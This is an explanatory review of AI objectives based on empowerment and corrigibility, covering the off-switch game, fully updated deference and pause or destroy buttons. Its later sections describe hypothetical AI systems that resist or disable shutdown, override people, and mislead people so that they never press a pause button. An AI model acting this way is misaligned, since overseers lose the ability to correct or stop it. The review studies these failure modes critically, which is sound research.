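log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1) ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

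where N is the number of goals, *e* is the average chance of failing to attain the goal, and h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the person will fail. This is the simplest case, with ζ at 1, no discount for delay, and a failure rate no worse than random guessing would give. With four goals and a 10% failure rate, the lower limit is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or about 1.37 bits. If people fail 75% of the time, which is no better than chance, it is 0.

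The lower limit holds because an observer who guessed the person's goal from what they ended up with would be right at least 90% of the time in this example. The upper limit holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does.

Neither limit holds in reverse. The switchboard gives the person plenty of empowerment but reveals nothing about their goals. Goal revelation, in turn, doesn't guarantee that people attain their goals. In one of the paper's examples, rewiring two doors so that each opens the other's room leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits, but people who used to succeed 90% of the time now always fail. A designer who wants to guarantee that people can attain their goals therefore has to measure attainment directly, which requires a list of goals.

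It is less clear how often the measures disagree in ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations to compare. The situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation 58% of the time, and the situation with the most goal revelation also had the highest lower limit 42% of the time. Most disagreements were small, since the situation with the highest lower limit ranked at about the 96th percentile for goal revelation on average. But every outcome in these simulations was a possible goal, so there were no chairs or switches to distort the measures. The danger may come more from a poor description of the world than from the choice of formula.

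The lower limit also suggests a way to combine preserving choice with goal inference. When people can attain more of their goals, their behaviour and its results reveal more about those goals. In the simulation by Du and colleagues, the robot learned nothing from a person who stood beside a block that covered their goal. If it had cleared the way first, the person could have shown it where they wanted to go.

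### Mixing the two approaches

Heitzig and Potham suggest a direct way to mix the approaches. The robot replaces the plain sum over goals with an average that depends on its current beliefs:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g b(g) · C(s, g)^ζ

Here C(s, g) is the person's chance of attaining goal *g*, and b(g) is the probability the robot assigns to that goal. The robot starts with equal probabilities and updates them as it watches the person. By adjusting how fast the robot learns and forgets, the designer could set it anywhere between only empowering people and only pursuing their inferred goals.

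Suppose the robot in the original hallway has two options. It can open both doors, after which the person reaches the room they want 80% of the time, or it can guide them to B, which always gets them there but rules out C. With ζ at 2, opening both doors scores log₂ 0.64 whatever the robot believes, and guiding the person scores log₂ b(B), so the robot starts guiding once b(B) passes 0.64. In the noticeboard case, b(B) is 0.84 after three steps, so the robot would lead the person to a room they never wanted.

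Forgetting helps a little. If the robot moved its estimate 60% of the way back to 0.5 before acting, 0.84 would become about 0.636, and the robot would open both doors. But a fourth step towards B would raise the original estimate to 0.90 and the adjusted one to 0.66, so the robot would start guiding again. The designer could prevent this by capping b(B) below 0.64. The right cap depends on how often people want something that isn't on the robot's list.

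## When keeping options open conflicts with what people want

People often want things that use up their options. A pilot wants to land and a couple may want a child, and a system that maximises choice can get in the way of both. Du and colleagues saw this with their Lunar Lander copilot, whose reward combined landing with a bonus for control over the craft. When they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing.

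The copilot can score more by hovering than by landing, because it receives the bonus at every step in the air and landing ends the game. Suppose that landing scores 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and the bonus is 5*c* per step, where *c* is its weight (the figures are invented). A copilot that lands after 200 steps scores 100 + 1,000*c*. One that hovers for the full 1,000 steps scores 5,000*c* − 100, which is higher when *c* is above 0.05.

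The copilot could earn a bonus for control while ignoring the pilot because the bonus measured how far random commands would scatter the craft if nothing overrode them. If the copilot ignores every command, the pilot's true empowerment is zero, so part of the problem was a measurement error. A better measure would stop a system from blocking everything a person tries to do, but it might still let the system block the one option that would close off the others.

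### Goals that use up options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Its example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children in order to keep such options open.

Suppose a couple can holiday in eight places, or in only two once they have a child. If they can also choose to have a child, they have nine possible outcomes, or 3.17 bits of empowerment. If they have the child in the first year, they have 1 bit in each of the next nine years, which makes about 12 bits over the decade. If the assistant prevents them from having a child, they have 3 bits every year, or 30 bits over the decade. Ruling out the child therefore reduces their empowerment by 0.17 bits in the first year but increases it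 by 2 bits in each later year.

Parenthood also opens up possibilities that childless people don't have, and a measure that included enough of these might favour having a child. But then the couple's freedom to start a family depends on how the designer listed the outcomes. Some commitments also narrow a person's options no matter how carefully the designer lists the outcomes. In a comment on Cannell's post about empowerment, Zhao gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

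Another participant in that discussion replied that the lander game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing, hovering would end in a crash and landing would keep more options open. That is right about the lander, but a longer horizon makes other cases worse. Zhao points out that a system with a very long horizon might never let people spend their money, because savings always keep more options open than any purchase.

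### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the bonus a small weight. Du and colleagues tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. With the invented figures above, that weight makes landing worth 101 and hovering worth −95. But they could find a good weight only because they knew the pilot was supposed to land and could count the landings. With a small weight, the rest of the reward function determines most decisions, so someone still has to include the person's goal in it. Zhao concludes that empowerment is "not a safe target for optimization". This seems right for a system that maximises only empowerment, since no other term can outweigh it.

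A second remedy is to measure choice under the person's actual behaviour, as effective empowerment does. If the couple always spend their holidays with the same relatives, their choice of destination carries no information, so the assistant would protect nothing by preventing them from having a child. But if they pick a different place each year, preventing a child would still protect that choice. The remedy therefore works best for people who weren't using the options they are about to lose. It also leaves unused options unprotected, such as room C for someone who has always gone to B.

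Heitzig and Potham count a goal as fully attained once the person reaches it. A couple with a child have therefore attained one goal and can still attain two others, the two holidays, which gives them log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 1 bit. The total for the decade rises to about 17 bits, still well below 30. On these figures, blocking the child also scores higher under their formula for combining power over time, because years with little power lower the score disproportionately.

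Another drawback of their rule is that it counts a goal as attained even if the person loses it a moment later, so a marriage that lasts a day counts as much as one that lasts for life. A designer could list "still married in ten years" as a separate goal, but would have to think of it.

The last remedy is to keep options open until the person commits to something and then switch to goal inference. Zhao imagines a separate module that detects when someone intends to commit. This could have let the pilot land. However, the system has to recognise the commitment and identify the goal just before a step that may be irreversible, when a wrong guess does the most damage. A robot that mistook the walk to the noticeboard for a commitment to room B would stop protecting the person's other options too early. It could ask the person instead, but asking takes time and people sometimes answer wrongly.

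### Menus that are too long

More options can also be worse for someone who wants to keep choosing, because people make mistakes and extra options give them more ways to choose badly.

Heitzig and Potham model this with a noisily rational person who wants one item on a menu of *k*. The person picks the right item with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

If each item satisfies a different goal, the person's power is log₂(k · C^ζ). With the rationality β and the reliability exponent ζ both at 2, this gives:

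| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Human power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits |

A menu of six items is best, very slightly ahead of seven. A menu of 20 gives the person hardly more power than a menu of two. An assistant that maximised the number of available actions would keep adding items.

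The result depends heavily on both settings. If the designer lowers ζ to 1.5, the best length rises to about 13. If a search box or a sensible order raises β to 3, the best length rises to about 19. Helping people find things on a long menu may therefore be better than shortening it, especially for someone whose choice would have been cut.

The formula gives the number of items but not which ones to keep. In a related example, Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a few buttons that each start a different plan. The robot groups similar goals and assigns each button the plan that best serves one group. This covers many goals with few buttons, but there may be no suitable button for a person with an unusual goal.

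### Asking before acting

Mistakes also give an assistant a reason to check an order before carrying it out. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and says the wrong thing with probability ε each time. The robot acts only after an order and k − 1 confirmations. If any answer disagrees with the order, they start again. The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted by γ_h for each step, is

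C = γ_h^k · (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k · q)

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k is the chance of having to start again.

Here *k* counts the order as well as the confirmations, so k = 2 means one confirmation. That is the best value when the error rate is 10% and γ_h is 0.99. Acting on the order alone gives a score of 0.891, one confirmation gives 0.964, and two give 0.958. One confirmation reduces the chance of the robot eventually doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. A second would reduce it to about 0.1%, but that gain is too small to justify the extra delay.

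If a person makes mistakes 1% of the time, the robot should obey at once. At 30% it should ask for two confirmations, but at 48% it should go back to asking for one, because someone who makes that many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct order.

This is a sensible way to catch slips. It helps less when a person misunderstands what A will do, because they will probably confirm the same misunderstanding, while the formula assumes that errors in each answer are independent.

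The result also doesn't settle whether the robot would let people make irreversible choices. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would eventually obey, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. But their proof covers only a robot that ignores future power and has already committed to obeying after some number of confirmations, so refusing isn't among its choices. A robot that looked ten years ahead might still have a reason to refuse the couple, because refusing would block one of their goals but protect several others.

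### Temptation

Some people want fewer options even though they would choose correctly from a larger set. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who decides in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. They rank a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food first, one that serves both second, and one that serves only hamburgers last. This breaks one of Kreps's conditions, that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

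Gul and Pesendorfer represent such preferences with the formula

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u(x) is how good the person considers meal *x* when there is no temptation, and v(x) is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 3. The vegetarian menu is then worth 5, and the hamburger menu is worth 1. With both on the menu, the person still picks the vegetarian meal, but the menu is worth only 5 − 3 = 2, because resisting the hamburger takes effort. If the craving rose to 6, they would give in, and the menu would be worth 1. An assistant that counts options would add the hamburger in either case and record a gain of 1 bit.

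Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked in a laboratory for people who expect to resist a temptation but would still rather not have to. Participants did a tedious task and could be tempted to stop and read a story. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. A random draw then gave access to some who had asked not to have it, so Toussaert could see whether they resisted. Between a quarter and a third of participants had preferences that fit this description.

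The formula assumes that only the most tempting item matters. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom behind the formula excludes some kinds of temptation. For example, a person might be able to resist a hamburger or a cake alone but find it exhausting to resist both. *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2015) weakens the theory differently, by letting self-control fade when temptation is present. Someone who turns down a hamburger today may accept it tomorrow because there is also a cake. A robot that learned the person's preferences from today's lunch would then mispredict tomorrow's choice.

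Removing temptations isn't a good general answer, because an assistant can't easily tell a temptation from a treat. It could instead give the person a lock for the cupboard. Suppose the person has two possible goals, eating well, which they achieve 60% of the time when they try, and eating the hamburger, which they always achieve. With ζ at 2, their power in Heitzig and Potham's measure is log₂(0.36 + 1), or about 0.44 bits. With a lock they can use in the morning, they can reliably achieve either goal, and their power rises to 1 bit.

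By noon, however, a person who used the lock has only one meal available, which is 0 bits of choice. A robot that recalculated then would have a reason to open the cupboard. To help someone who wants to limit their own later choices, the robot has to let the morning's decision partly constrain its later calculations.

### Respecting a choice and protecting later ones

People often use "autonomy" to cover both the duty to respect a choice a person has made and the duty to protect their ability to choose later. The lock example separates the two. An assistant can usually fulfill both, but they conflict most sharply when someone intends to harm themselves.

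Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them that way, although they haven't analysed this case formally. Having the means gives the person more options now, but they may lose many more later, and the robot is expected to prioritise the later options. The person's reasons affect the decision only through the robot's prediction of what they will do.

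*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) puts respect for people's choices first. It proposes Simulation Theology, a constructed worldview in which our universe is a simulation that exists to train humanity. Overriding people's choices would spoil the training, so an AI system that held this worldview would have a reason to respect them. Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology, but its rules about choice can be judged without accepting that we live in a simulation.

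Under these rules, the system doesn't override a competent person's informed refusal of help, even if the help would save their life, though it may offer help and information. If it can't know the person's choice because they are unconscious, in shock or too young to decide, it protects their ability to choose, so it helps in an emergency. The person can refuse help later but can't reverse a death. Respecting a person's choice doesn't include helping them coerce or harm someone else.

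The couple is an easy case under this order, since they have decided to have a child and the system has no reason to stop them. Self-harm is a harder case. In the discussion of Cannell's post, one participant said that a system maximising empowerment would prevent suicide, and counted this in empowerment's favour. The participant argued that a wish to die comes from suffering, and that most people would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could. Zhao replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and can be the moral choice in some situations.

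The two positions fit different cases. Someone in a sudden crisis may later be glad that another person stepped in, and protecting their future choices seems right. Someone who has thought for months about refusing further treatment for a terminal illness has a much stronger claim to have that decision respected. A system that counted future options would favour intervening in both cases, because death ends all of them. If it instead respected the person's choice, it would intervene in neither, unless it could judge whether the person was competent and informed. Habdank's exception for people in shock covers some crises but leaves that judgement to the system.

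Refusing help also differs from asking for it. A system can accept a refusal without agreeing to supply the means of self-harm, and Habdank's rule about refusals doesn't by itself require it to supply them. When a system is unsure, it should probably offer support and bring in someone qualified to judge. A short delay usually harms a person with a settled decision far less than a mistake would harm a person in crisis. But a system that delays indefinitely is overriding the person's choice.

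### Treating means as ends

People want most of their options for the sake of something else, so a system that maximises options may be treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this mistake can have very bad results, although it covers reward functions in general rather than empowerment.

Their main example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a preparatory state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount. The agent must pass through the preparatory state to reach the goal, and then returns to the ordinary state for a long time. If the goal is worth 20 and each visit to the ordinary state lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

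Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the preparatory state +1, a twentieth of the goal's value. Going round the cycle appears to earn 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the preparatory state appears to earn 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result, even though the reward function was nearly right.

According to Marklund and colleagues, such small errors are dangerous when the agent can't visit the best states often and can stay as long as it likes in useful but unrewarding states. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. If its reward function values each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, the AI may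 keep repeating short exercises and never cure anyone, because cured patients leave.

The lander meets both conditions. The pilot can land only once per game, but the copilot can hover until time runs out. The couple's holidays have a similar structure. The theorem doesn't apply directly, however, because it covers only the three-state example and reward functions that mix the person's true reward with how promising each state is for that person. Empowerment measures how useful a state would be for many possible goals. That difference doesn't help much, since a system that maximises only empowerment gives the person's actual goal no weight, which is a larger error than the one in the example.

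The argument is weaker when its conditions don't hold. For example, someone who reads one book today can usually read another tomorrow, so an assistant that values options has little reason to interfere. The argument is also weaker for anyone who thinks choice is partly good in itself, because it is then right to give the assistant some reward for keeping options open. But hardly anyone thinks choice is the *only* good, and the problem in the couple's case arises whenever the assistant gives future options enough weight to outweigh having the child.

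The result doesn't favour ordinary preference learning either. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the future they expect, the standard method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. In their example, an agent trained on the learned reward function also gets stuck in the preparatory state. Both approaches therefore have to separate what people want from what helps them get it.

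Marklund and colleagues mention an older technique that rewards progress without changing which plan is best. Applied to empowerment, it would reward the robot for increasing a person's control and penalize it for decreasing that control. Suppose the designer sets control to zero at the end of every game. A copilot that raised control from 1 bit to 3 would get +2, nothing more for hovering, and −3 on landing. The total would be −1 whatever the copilot did before the game ended. The bonus can therefore help the copilot learn faster without giving it a reason to hover. But it also can't influence what the copilot finally aims for, so the designer has to supply the goal.

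## Correction and shutdown

Designers will sometimes give a system the wrong goal, and people then need to be able to change the goal or switch the system off. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, pause it or shut it down. A system isn't automatically corrigible, because it can't pursue its goal once it has been stopped. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Value learning and choice preservation each give a system a reason to let people stop it, but neither reason holds in every case.

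### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a person's reward function without knowing what it is, as in an assistance game. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

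Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains from waiting because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to trip the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting could never beat the better of acting at once and switching off.

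Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 · (1 − ε) · 10 − 0.4 · ε · 10 = 6 − 10ε

At an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the robot acts without waiting.

More generally, let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose *p* is at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε, so the robot waits only if the person's error rate, ε, is below 1 − p. It defers only to someone it considers less likely to be mistaken than itself. If it is 99% sure the action is good, it waits only if the person's error rate is below 1%. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing even when the person is never wrong, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

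The robot in the hallway was 84% sure that the person heading for the noticeboard wanted room B. With these payoffs, if it expected someone to err more than 16% of the time, it would go ahead without waiting for them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the case where the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² · (average slope) − |μ| · (probability of an override)

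The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides happened at random. The robot therefore does better by waiting when it is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely track the action's value.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can make a robot defer more reliably by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but it may then defer when acting would be better. In the example above, a robot that treated the odds as 50:50 would defer to someone who errs 45% of the time, even though the actual expected value is 1.5 for deferring and 2 for acting.

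### Errors the machine isn't uncertain about

The robot's uncertainty protects people only if it covers the mistake its designers made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky option is worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses that option whatever the person says.

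The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the person. But no answer from the person would change its choice, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The disaster happens in 5% of games and causes an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can make up in the other games. Adding an off switch after the first step doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates a higher expected payoff from carrying on.

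Carey then tries some repairs. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe option and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This yields 0.9 on average. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route. Another repair gives the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then even a sound machine shuts down and nobody benefits. A more careful repair gives the machine exactly the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, such as spare parts from the dismantled button.

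Checking the machine's predictions against people's behaviour can miss errors too. Suppose its software uses one label for both "shut down" and "carry on". Each time the person chooses shutdown, the machine records the shared label, which is also the label it predicted. It therefore passes the check even though it carries on after the person chose shutdown.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such machines treat a shutdown order as evidence. It helps when the machine works correctly and the person has made a mistake. But people mostly need an off switch for machines that malfunction, so Carey's objection seems right for a switch of last resort. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine must also have no reason to remove it. Carey thinks assistance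 games could include such a module, but the module would then protect people where the machine's uncertainty didn't.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, builds a general objection on this possibility.

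Suppose a machine has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities. The best compromise scores 50 out of 100 whichever is correct. If the machine shuts down, people left to themselves will reach 70, so shutting down looks better than compromising. But the machine expects to reach nearly 100 if it avoids shutdown and studies people until it knows which possibility is correct, so it resists being shut down.

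Resisting shutdown might serve people if one of the possibilities the machine is considering is what they really want, but it is dangerous if none of them is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and tries to learn it, but once it knows the colour is red, it has no more reason to consult people. It can also predict that it will learn the colour one way or another, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown now.

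The same article reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argues that "keep observing" is itself an action, so a machine unsure whether people would allow it should announce its plan and wait. He adds that if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. Yudkowsky replies that a machine will stop learning once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and will defend itself beforehand so that it can act at that point.

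Russell also says that the machine becomes certain of something terrible only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. If its final model is slightly wrong but still gets people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably do better with it than on their own. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule anyone can now write to end up far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

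Russell's second reply is sound if the loss is that small, but designers can't assume it is just because the reward function looks nearly right. A small error in the reward function led Marklund and colleagues' agent to the worst possible result. Fully updated deference therefore seems to be mainly a consequence of misspecification rather than a separate flaw in value learning. It shows that the robot's reason to defer is temporary. An ordinary assistant that can learn what its user wants only by asking will keep that reason longer than a system that can predict the answer.

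### Pausing and destroying a robot that increases human power

A robot that maximises human power has a reason to let people stop it, because a working pause button gives a person one more choice. Learning more about people doesn't remove this reason, since the robot doesn't estimate what they want. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has *y* bits of power while the robot is helping and *x* bits otherwise, and each working button adds 1 bit. The person can undo a pause, but destroying the robot leaves them with *x* bits permanently.

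Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. If the robot is paused, the person loses its help for a while. If it is destroyed, the person loses its help at every later step, and that loss normally outweighs the 1 bit of extra choice the destroy button provides. The robot leaves the destroy button working only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to press it.

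It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use it too often or thinks they depend on it too much. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where *y* is 100 and *x* is 90, it allows pausing only if it expects to spend less than about one step in eleven paused. However, their derivation seems to raise the number of bits to a power, where their objective raises 2 to the number of bits. With the objective as they define it, and with ξ and η both at 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none if

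γ_r · p · (2^d − 1) < 1

where *p* is now the share of time it expects to spend paused, *d* = y − x is the help it gives in bits, and γ_r is its discount factor. The general result survives, but the robot becomes much less tolerant as its help grows. With γ_r at 0.99 and no working destroy button, the limits are:

| Help the robot gives | Most time it will accept being paused |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any amount |
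| 2 bits | 34% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

For a robot that gives 2 bits of help and expects to be paused a tenth of the time, also enabling the destroy button is worthwhile only if the chance of someone pressing it is below about one in a thousand per step, or roughly once in three years if a step is a day.

These limits are reasonable for a device like a ventilator, which shouldn't have a prominent off switch. But *d* is the robot's own estimate, so a robot that gives no help but calculates that it gives 10 bits will disable its pause button, even though people need to stop it. Carey's faulty machine fails in the same way. People can't avoid the problem by pausing the robot indefinitely, because a robot that foresees this will disable the button unless its help is worth no more than about 1 bit.

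### Gaining power and shaping beliefs

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to protect its own existence and functioning. If it also gains power from research that only it can understand, the two tendencies reinforce each other. The more people rely on that research, the larger *d* becomes and the less willing the robot is to be stopped.

The robot can have a reason to mislead people about one another, and the pause result suggests that it may also have a reason to mislead them about itself. Heitzig and Potham's analysis holds *p* fixed, but the formula favours a low *p*. A robot that could influence people would gain by leaving the button enabled and persuading them that they never need it. Heitzig and Potham's suggested penalty for misleading people wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour.

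The robot's readiness to make binding commitments wouldn't solve the problem either. In the case for which Heitzig and Potham give a proof, the robot commits to the plan it would have followed anyway, so the commitment would make a refusal to shut down more predictable without making it less likely.

One of Heitzig and Potham's proposed safeguards could help more. Designers could make the robot assume that, at each step, it has a small chance of turning into a robot that *minimises* human power. It would then have a reason to leave people some way to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham haven't worked out how large the assumed chance would need to be.

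### Corrigibility as the only aim

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI system whose only goal is to empower a designated person or group, the *principal*, to understand, guide and correct it. The system keeps itself running only because the principal may need it, and a shutdown order immediately overrides that reason. It also points out its own possible flaws and asks for advice before doing anything irreversible.

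Potham also co-wrote the work on human power, which covers whatever people might want to achieve. In this proposal, "empower" refers only to the principal's control over the system. This narrower aim removes the conflict over the destroy button, because losing a helpful system doesn't count against obeying. Corrigibility has to be the only aim because another aim could bring the conflict back. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms, a system that also aims to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who would interrupt that work.

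Potham and Harms illustrate the aim with short stories for training. An agent told to draw cats should draw them, even though cat pictures give nobody more control, because ignoring an order would weaken the principal's ability to correct it. The principal has complete control, with no protection for anyone else, so an agent fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. It also fails if it is told to throw away the food in a pantry and gives the unexpired tins to a food bank.

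Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits on some harmful actions, even when the principal orders them. These technical limits are in tension with the proposal, because a principal can't correct a limit that they can't remove. Harms calls the approach "extremely dangerous" and would prefer that the world slow down AI development.

The aim has also proved hard to write as a formula. Harms first measured a person's power as the difference between two averages, both scored by the same set of values. The first was how well things turn out when the person holds those values and their actions reflect them. The second was how well things turn out when the person's values and actions are both different. Harms later noticed that a system could widen the gap by making the second case terrible. People in that case are still acting on the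 values they actually have, as they do in ordinary life, so the formula rewarded ruining ordinary life, and Harms has abandoned it.

Potham and Harms hope that small errors would be corrected, because a nearly corrigible system would help its principal find them. Harms has since become less confident of this, because a small change to a system can greatly change how corrigible it is. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that the approach would improve a superintelligent system's behaviour on an early enough attempt.

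### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with colleagues, has proposed a different test. An AI system is *non-obstructive* if switching it on leaves a person no worse off for any goal on a list. In symbols,

A(g | on) ≥ A(g | off) for every goal *g* on the list

where A is how well the person would do if they pursued that goal.

Requiring that the robot not be obstructive protects each goal separately, which maximizing human power doesn't. Suppose that without the robot, a person could attain each of four goals half the time. With the robot, they could always attain three of them, but the fourth only 10% of the time. With ζ at 2, their human power rises from 0 bits to about 1.6 bits. The robot is still obstructive, because someone who wanted the fourth goal would be better off without the robot.

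The test also doesn't require the designer to weigh the goals against each other. But it permits a robot that does nothing, and with a long list of goals it would forbid almost everything else, since nearly any action makes some goal harder to achieve. The comparison with "off" also becomes easier to pass if people have forgotten how to manage without the robot or would replace it with a similar one. The robot can then do a great deal of harm before they are worse off than they would be without it.

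Non-obstruction doesn't directly require the robot to obey a shutdown order. The robot may refuse if every goal on the list remains at least as attainable as it would have been with the robot off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) connect non-obstruction to a stricter property, shutdown instructability. They prove that this property implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

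### One order, four responses

Suppose an assistant runs the doors, heating and medicine reminders in a care home. The manager orders it permanently deleted, but the residents want to keep it.

| Basis of the system | Response to the order | What it protects that the others may not |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Complies if it trusts the manager's judgement more than its own | What people want, when an order is a slip |
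| Human power | Probably refuses if the residents would lose much power | People affected by an order they didn't give |
| Corrigibility alone | Complies if the manager is its principal | The ability to stop a system that is wrong about everything else |
| Non-obstruction | May do either | Each listed goal, against being traded for the others |

The residents have a good case for the second response if the assistant is working well, but only the third reliably lets someone stop it if it isn't. People can restart an assistant that obeyed a mistaken order to pause, but they may be unable to undo what a faulty one did after refusing. This favours having the assistant always obey an order to pause, and leaving permanent deletion to a separate human process in which the residents have a say.

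### Separating correction from the goal

A designer could try to add that kind of obedience to a system with some other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that if an agent maximises the long-run sum of a single reward, no choice of reward can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can switch off or tamper with its own reward. This is a reason to doubt Heitzig and Potham's hope that corrigibility will emerge from one objective. The paper instead ranks separate objectives, with deferring to people first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Under this ranking, no amount of success at the task can outweigh obedience.

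*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes how an agent scores its actions. Suppose working normally would earn the agent a reward of 10 if nobody interfered, but people are about to change its goal, so it will earn only 4 as measured by its old goal. Blocking the change first would earn 9. An ordinary agent blocks the change because 9 is more than 4. Hudson's agent scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the agent could have rejected changes without giving up any reward. Working normally then scores 10 and blocking scores 9, so the agent works normally and leaves people free to change its goal.

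The agent must also choose each action for its immediate score, without planning to raise later scores, which seems to put it outside the impossibility result. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal, which includes bad ones, and performs as well as any corrigible goal can. The agent has no reason to resist correction, but unlike Potham and Harms's system, it doesn't seem to have a reason to help people notice that it needs correcting.
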